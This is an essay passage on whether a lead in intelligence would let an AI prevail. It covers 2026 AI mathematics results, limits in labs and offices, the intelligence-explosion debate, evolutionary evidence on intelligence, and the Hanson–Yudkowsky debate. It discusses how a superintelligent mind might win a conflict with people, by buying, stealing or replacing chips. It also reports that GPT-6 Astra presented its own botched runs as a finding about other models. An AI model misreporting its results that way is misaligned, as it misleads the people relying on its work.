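AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of a method that bypasses a bottleneck. Working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts most shapes in minutes, so biologists can often skip that work. But AlphaFold itself depended on slow laboratory work, because DeepMind trained it on around 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century.

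Another reply is that a small lead can decide a contest with many rounds. Suppose the more intelligent of two rivals wins each round with a probability of only 52 percent, perhaps because the situation is chaotic or there is hardly any headroom. That side has a 66 percent chance of winning most of 101 rounds, a 90 percent chance over 1,001, and more than 99.99 percent over 10,001. A trader who makes thousands of deals therefore benefits from a tiny edge, while luck matters much more for a general, who may fight only three or four decisive battles.

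Bottlenecks that both sides face don't necessarily protect the side that thinks more slowly. If thinking takes just 1 percent of a ten-year project, doing it instantly saves about five weeks. That is a trivial gain for humanity, but it could be enough to get a patent before a rival.

Mathematicians recently experienced such a race. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and on 1 September set its newest model to work on the rest. About a week later, OpenAI had a solution to a problem about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an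 approach it learned about from them.

A third reply is that software can be copied, so one intelligent program can become many. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, copies of AI that worked on the task independently, at a cost in the "millions of dollars", or hundreds of dollars per agent. Training a brilliant mathematician takes more than twenty years and yields one mathematician, whereas a company can copy a trained model in minutes. Amodei expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people.

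This is the strongest of these replies, but it changes the compensation claim, which was that a lead in intelligence could make up for being outnumbered. A mind that can copy itself ten million times isn't outnumbered, and its advantage would come from collective intelligence. Ten million copies can't make cells grow faster, and adding more copies won't remove a blind spot they all share. The copies also need chips and electricity that somebody owns.

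### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Until recently, arguments about these limits relied on hypothetical minds. AI now provides some evidence, because it has surpassed people in a few fields but not in others. It has advanced fastest in mathematics, where most of the limits hardly apply. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, patients or licences, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

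In 2021, AI systems struggled with arithmetic puzzles for schoolchildren. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the paid version of ChatGPT. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000.

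Twelve days later, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room someone needs to turn a needle around. Mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case of that conjecture until 2025.

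These results suggest that mathematics had far more room for rapid progress than the slow pace of human work implied. The October release included a proof about the Riemann zeta function, a formula that governs how prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, holds that all the important zeros of this function lie on a single line. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Before that, mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region. Within weeks, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the whole hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

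Still, the 372 problems were less than a tenth of those OpenAI tried, and the model fully solved only about 6 percent of the total. Mathematics also has a new bottleneck, because people now have to understand hundreds of papers that no person wrote. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

### Laboratories and offices

Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test of an idea in biology is "slow, costly, and partially informative". Someone has to make a protein and try it in a living system before they know what it does.

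In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would let someone who works 45 hours a week do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25 percent who said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI.

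Extra ideas can be valuable even when the backlog is growing. A laboratory that can test ten ideas does better with a hundred to choose from than with twenty, if it can tell which are promising. The survey also reflects how people use AI now, which is mostly for help with desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The survey is therefore good evidence about where the bottleneck is today, but much weaker evidence about whether a better mind could find a way around it.

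Office work needs no laboratory experiments, but AI has not overtaken people there as it has in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements in October 2026. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models.

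In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including two newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 reached about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's general index of ability. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65 percent still means a failed task, because a manager would send the work back. Once a model does a task well enough, people hand it over to the model. Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

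A gradual improvement can have a sudden effect. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole job 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the job 90 percent of the time, and a company might then stop checking every result. But jobs differ in how many steps they have and how much harm a mistake does, so companies will stop checking at different times for different jobs. The economy could therefore change fairly smoothly even if AI took over each job abruptly.

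### Is AI research more like mathematics or biology?

The answer matters because AIs that are better at AI research could build still better ones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo says an intelligence explosion is more than 50 percent likely to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the probability at 10 to 20 percent.

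Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly the same, but better AIs use it more efficiently to make still better AIs. This would repeat for many rounds before progress stalled, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of this, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over all of AI research within a few years, most likely in 2027. He thinks weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly.

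This scenario requires ten years of progress in six months, which is a twentyfold speed-up. If researchers ran the same experiments as before, that would be possible only if everything other than thinking takes up at most 5 percent of their time today. But AI research involves a lot of waiting for training runs to finish. Kokotajlo's side therefore has to assume either that these runs matter less than they seem to or that clever researchers could learn as much from fewer and smaller ones. The second assumption is plausible, but nobody knows how far such savings could go.

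Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, leans towards the comparison with mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research also offers results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't improve on by cheating. Patel replies that good ideas in AI tend to help everywhere. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

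Patel's reply explains why progress on one measure often spreads, but Wu's objection fits what happened at Epoch, where GPT-6 Astra could run an experiment on other models but couldn't tell a finding from its own mistake. AI research probably falls between mathematics and biology. Its experiments take hours or weeks instead of the years a study of aging in mice can take, but they still cost money, and a good score can be misleading.

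### One threshold or many?

Patel remarks that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Mollick (2026) calls such uneven ability "jagged" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. This unevenness appears even within computer work. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

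This unevenness has two causes. One is that AI is bad at some tasks, such as editing video. That shows that current AI isn't equally intelligent at everything, but it is little evidence of what would limit a mind that was. The other is that some tasks have limits that would remain for any mind. Patients in a clinical trial, for example, take just as long to recover whoever designed the trial. Such limits count against there being a single level of intelligence beyond which nothing else matters. Someone could reasonably say that AI has passed a threshold in mathematics, but the threshold for drug development would be different, and some tasks may not have one.

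A very intelligent mind wouldn't have to excel at everything, though. It could earn money from work limited mainly by thinking, such as writing software or trading, and pay people to do the slow work. Its prospects in a conflict would then depend on whatever it needed but couldn't buy, steal or replace. The most advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because only a few factories can make them, and for now people run all of those factories.

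## How much can one human lineage tell us?

Only one lineage on Earth has built a technological civilisation. Besides greater intelligence, the ancestors of modern humans acquired language, free hands, a long childhood, cooperation far beyond the family and, eventually, large connected populations. Because all these changes occurred in the same lineage, we can't tell from its history alone which of them produced that civilisation.

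If each of these six traits is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the human case is one of them. Other animals provide a few more. Dolphins have large brains and cooperate, but they have no hands. Octopuses have eight dexterous arms and solve problems well, but most live for only a year or two and never meet their parents. Ants have tiny brains but cooperate in enormous numbers. None of these animals has anything like human control over its surroundings, so no single trait seems to be enough. But this doesn't show how much of the human lead is due to intelligence. If the traits multiply each other's effects, removing any one would remove nearly all of that lead, and there is no correct way to divide the credit among them.

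The traits also helped cause each other, as Pinker argued about reasoning, language and cooperation. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gives another example in his exchange with the astronomer Carl Sagan, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). A human baby is helpless while its large brain finishes growing, so someone has to carry it. Mothers may have been able to do this only after hominins left the trees completely and no longer needed their arms for climbing.

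Other hominins add less evidence than the same number of unrelated species would. Neanderthals and modern humans both had large brains, but they inherited much of that size, along with their hands, upright walking and toolmaking, from a common ancestor that lived more than half a million years ago. Brain size kept increasing in both lineages after they separated, so part of the increase happened twice, but in very similar animals.

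### Why is high intelligence so rare?

Mayr and Sagan debated whether it is worth searching for radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr thought it was not, because high intelligence is so rare on Earth. Life consisted only of bacteria and similar cells for about two billion years. Of the 60 to 80 main animal lineages that then appeared, he thought only one led to genuine intelligence, and only one of about 24 orders of mammals within that lineage did. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species have existed and noted that only one founded a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved scores of times.

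He could think of only two explanations. Either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. If selection seldom favours intelligence, its benefits usually don't outweigh its drawbacks, which counts against a general rule that the cleverer species wins. But if intelligence is merely hard to acquire, it could still be overwhelmingly valuable to the rare species that gets it. Even the first explanation concerns only the number of offspring, which is a poor guide to an ability's eventual impact, as Christiano argued about chimpanzees.

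Sagan replied that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants should then have become smart, but have not. Sagan pointed out that we are the smart descendants of some ancient single-celled organisms. That is true, but it misses Mayr's point about all the lineages that prospered without becoming smart. Other things are also seldom equal, because a brain needs energy and some organisms, such as oaks, could do very little with one.

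Sagan's objection to Mayr's numbers is much better. Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is useful only if we can generalise from Earth. But Earth produced a technological species billions of years before the end of the Sun's life, so if we generalise from it, other planets with as many species should produce one too.

The arithmetic supports him. If each species has a 1 in 50 billion chance of founding a civilisation, and a planet produces 50 billion species, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. This calculation assumes the species are independent, which they are not, but it shows that tiny odds for each species don't imply tiny odds for a planet. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes a similar reply by the astrophysicist Adam Frank, who calculated that even Mayr's odds imply at least ten million technological civilisations over the history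 of the universe.

Mayr and Sagan had the same disagreement about human history. Mayr counted at least 20 civilisations in the last 10,000 years, only one of which developed radio. Sagan asked whether the Aztecs might have developed it in a few more centuries or millennia if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation. A slightly more capable competitor can eliminate others that would have reached the same point later, so a single survivor doesn't prove that the achievement was improbable.

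### Long noses and large brains

Sagan also believed that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver disputes this in *Paleontological Tests* (2007). Lineweaver had asked Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien intelligence in 1960, for the best evidence that human-like intelligence tends to evolve. Drake answered that brains have grown steadily throughout the history of animals, even across mass extinctions.

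Lineweaver thinks this trend results from choosing the trait after seeing the outcome. Elephants have the longest noses relative to their bodies, so their ancestors' noses get shorter the further back you look. A graph of nose length would rise towards the present, but that wouldn't show that evolution favours long noses. Humans have the largest relative brains, so a graph of relative brain size in their ancestry must rise too. Lineweaver found that most other vertebrate groups kept about the same relative brain size after they split from the human line.

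Relative brain size increased separately in birds, in dolphins, and in hoofed mammals and carnivores. Lineweaver doubts that these cases are independent. The common ancestor of humans and dolphins, which lived about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and genes that could adjust the brain's growth. Similar changes in its descendants may reflect these inherited traits more than any universal pressure towards intelligence. Plants and fungi, which separated from animals much earlier, never evolved heads.

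This is a strong objection to predictions about aliens, who would share none of that ancestry, but a weaker one to claims about animals on Earth. Shared genes may explain why larger brains were easy to evolve, but selection still had to favour those brains in animals as different as crows and dolphins. The comparison with noses also shows that a rare trait can be valuable, since an elephant without its trunk would struggle to eat or drink.

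Lineweaver's warning about choosing the trait afterwards applies beyond fossils. People ask whether intelligence outweighs everything else partly because humans have more of it than other species do. Humans are also unusually good at throwing and at cooling themselves by sweating, and the most flattering trait may not be the most important cause of their success.

### What crows and octopuses can show

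*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses intelligent animals to examine a popular argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. The argument works only if human intelligence was reasonably easy to evolve, and animals outside the human line may indicate whether it was.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

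These animals make it unlikely that learning, memory and tool use are extremely hard to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the common ancestor may already have had some lucky feature that all its descendants needed. Octopus or crow brains may also work in a way that can't develop into anything like a human mind, much as a chess program can't develop into a general thinker.

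Apes are much closer to us, and they make the human mind look less exceptional. Mills, Macalady and colleagues review the animal evidence in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). Anthropologists have struggled to find any single trait behind human technology that is completely absent in other species. Human success could have come from a combination of traits, or from having several of them to a greater degree.

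These animals suggest that moderate intelligence evolves fairly readily. Like the great apes, they also show that it does not always lead to dominance. Lineweaver notes that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years.

Humans may have prevented other species from reaching their level. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder", meaning that the first species to succeed takes over the niche and drives potential rivals to extinction. This could explain why no other hominins are left, but not why no dolphin, ape or crow reached that level before there were humans to stop them.

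### Who gets to ask the question?

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where observers exist. However rarely intelligent life evolves, every civilisation will find that it evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of such a planet would see the same success in their own history that people see in Earth's.

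Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. One rule, the self-sampling assumption, is that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some group, called the reference class. A second rule, the self-indication assumption, is that they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose ten people will wake up in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and find you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the first rule, this would be certain after heads but only 1 percent likely after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The second rule starts by making tails 100 times as likely as heads, because a thousand people would exist instead of ten. The room number then cancels that out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

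The same disagreement affects what people may conclude from their own dominance. Suppose a thousand species as intelligent as humans have arisen on different planets. One hypothesis gives each species a 90 percent chance of becoming dominant, and the other gives each a 10 percent chance. We consider the hypotheses equally likely before seeing any evidence. We also assume that only members of dominant species ask which hypothesis is true, and that the same number of them ask in each dominant species.

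| How we treat human dominance | Weight for the 90% hypothesis | Weight for the 10% hypothesis | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if humans were picked at random from all intelligent species | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| Comparing only those who ask, within each hypothesis | 1 | 1 | Even |
| Also favouring the hypothesis with more people who ask | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |

In the second row, everyone who asks belongs to a dominant species under both hypotheses, so human dominance is not evidence for either one. In the third row, the ratio is 9 to 1 again, as in the naive calculation in the first row, but this time because there are 900 dominant species under one hypothesis and 100 under the other.

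The assumption that only members of dominant species ask about dominance is too strict. A forager 50,000 years ago could have wondered why some animals are more powerful than others. If a species that never becomes dominant contains a tenth as many people who ask as one that does, comparing the share of askers who belong to dominant species under each hypothesis gives odds of about 1.9 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that intelligence usually leads to dominance. Human dominance is then some evidence for that hypothesis, but much weaker evidence than it first appears.

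The self-indication assumption has strange consequences too. If we started out thinking that intelligence was equally likely to be easy or extremely hard to evolve, we would have to become almost certain that it was easy. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was easy, even if the biological evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times more probable. Anyone who accepts the assumption and gives even a small chance to the universe containing infinitely many people like us would also have to become certain that it does.

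The self-sampling assumption avoids these conclusions and still lets people learn from anything their own existence didn't require. Humans would exist even if crows couldn't bend wires, so the abilities of crows and octopuses are less biased evidence about how intelligence evolves than the greater abilities of humans.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter applied this kind of reasoning to the timing of human evolution in 1983. The Sun will shine for about ten billion years, and people appeared roughly halfway through. Carter saw no reason to expect evolution to take about as long to produce intelligent observers as a star lasts. It could easily take a thousand times less or a thousand times more. If it took much less time, people should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it probably takes much longer, so that most suitable planets never produce observers. The few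 that do will usually produce them late in the star's life, and observers can only find themselves on those planets.

Carter defined a hard step as a necessary stage that would take longer on average than the planet has. He first proposed one or two, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Newer estimates suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, long before the Sun dies, so humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through the habitable period. If there were seven hard steps, about 21 percent (0.8^7) of planets that produce observers would do so this early, compared with about 1 percent if there were twenty. Carter later revised his estimate upwards in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

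Shulman and Bostrom describe an analogy Robin Hanson used to explain a feature of the model. In it, many people each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. One lock takes an hour on average, another ten hours and another a hundred. Among the successes, all three will have taken about the same time, because anyone who spent much longer on one of them ran out of time. We can therefore infer little from the dates of hard steps about how hard each one was, but the steps should be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history.

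The path from ape to human does not appear to have been a long series of improbable accidents. If there were five hard steps and the last produced humans, the chance that any of the other four happened in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees is only about 0.5 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow at most one hard step in that period, and Yudkowsky thinks the time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans was too short for even one.

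Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Biologists usually suspect a hard step when something seems to have evolved only once, as complex cells, animals and humans apparently did. But it may have evolved at other times and left no trace. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba acquired the ability to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium, much as the ancestors of plants had done over a billion years earlier. Only three species with this newer arrangement are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have known about them. The first lineage to evolve a trait may also have prevented others from evolving it, as humans may have done.

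They also have a different explanation for why humans appeared so late. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need an atmosphere with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. Open fires need about 88 percent. Oxygen reached these levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91 percent of the way through Earth's history to date. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, humans appeared less than a third of the way through the period when they could have lived, so their timing would not be a striking coincidence.

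Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They suggest testing the two accounts by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen is common on old Earth-like planets, the early steps were probably not very hard. Oxygen made large-brained, fire-using animals possible, but it doesn't explain why none appeared for nearly 400 million years after that. Both accounts concern how often intelligent species arise, not how often they go on to dominate their planets.

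### Which past events should we compare?

Anyone who uses the rise of humans to predict what a greater intelligence would do has to decide which other events are comparable to that rise. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in blog posts in 2008, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson sees humans as one of four developments that greatly sped up growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He expected another transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. Doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. The forecast is bold, but it describes a whole economy speeding up rather than one machine taking over.

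This method is called the outside view. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's plans in detail. Yudkowsky agrees that the outside view works well for Christmas shopping, but he thinks it fails when the causes behind a pattern have changed.

Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. They learned in the 1970s that this relationship could change, after the US central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment and employers and workers came to expect it. Yudkowsky argues that past growth rates are similarly unreliable as a guide to AI, because they all depended on human brains that stayed about the same. If engineers could think a million times faster, they would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he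 sees no reason why designing the next computer chip should take them as long as before.

Yudkowsky prefers to model the causes, although he admits that this gives only loose predictions, such as that progress should speed up. Hanson objects that Yudkowsky's models rely on concepts he devised himself, whereas thousands of researchers have tested the concepts used to study economic growth. Hanson adds that two things can be similar for one purpose and not for another. A hammer resembles a mask to someone choosing wall decorations, but not to someone who needs to drive in a nail. Yudkowsky replies that putting brains, farming, industry and AI into one category nearly settles the conclusion in advance.

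Others have used different comparisons. According to Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computer chips' power, far past the point where machines would surpass people. Someone in an online discussion compared the arrival of superhuman AI to past beliefs that a new world was coming, which have never come true.

| Comparison | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Four past jumps in growth (Hanson) | The whole economy doubles every week to every month |
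| Moore's Law (Kurzweil) | Computing power keeps doubling at its usual pace |
| Past beliefs in a coming new world | Nothing of the kind happens |
| What better or faster minds would cause (Yudkowsky) | Progress becomes much faster, by an unknown amount |

Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent. Because they agreed about most of the historical facts, much of this difference came from how they grouped those facts.

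Hanson's four events are parts of a single history, so, like related hominin species, they are not independent trials. Humans needed animal brains, industry needed farming, and farming and industry both happened within one species. Hanson gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky's approach relies on even fewer cases, mainly the rise of human brains and the origin of life. A causal model can make up for a shortage of cases if someone has tested its parts separately, as physicists had before the first Moon rocket flew, but nobody had done so for a theory of how intelligence turns into power.

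Both men listed hand-coded programs and emulations of human brains as feasible routes to machine intelligence, and Hanson expected emulations to come first. Developers have since made the most capable AI by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data instead.
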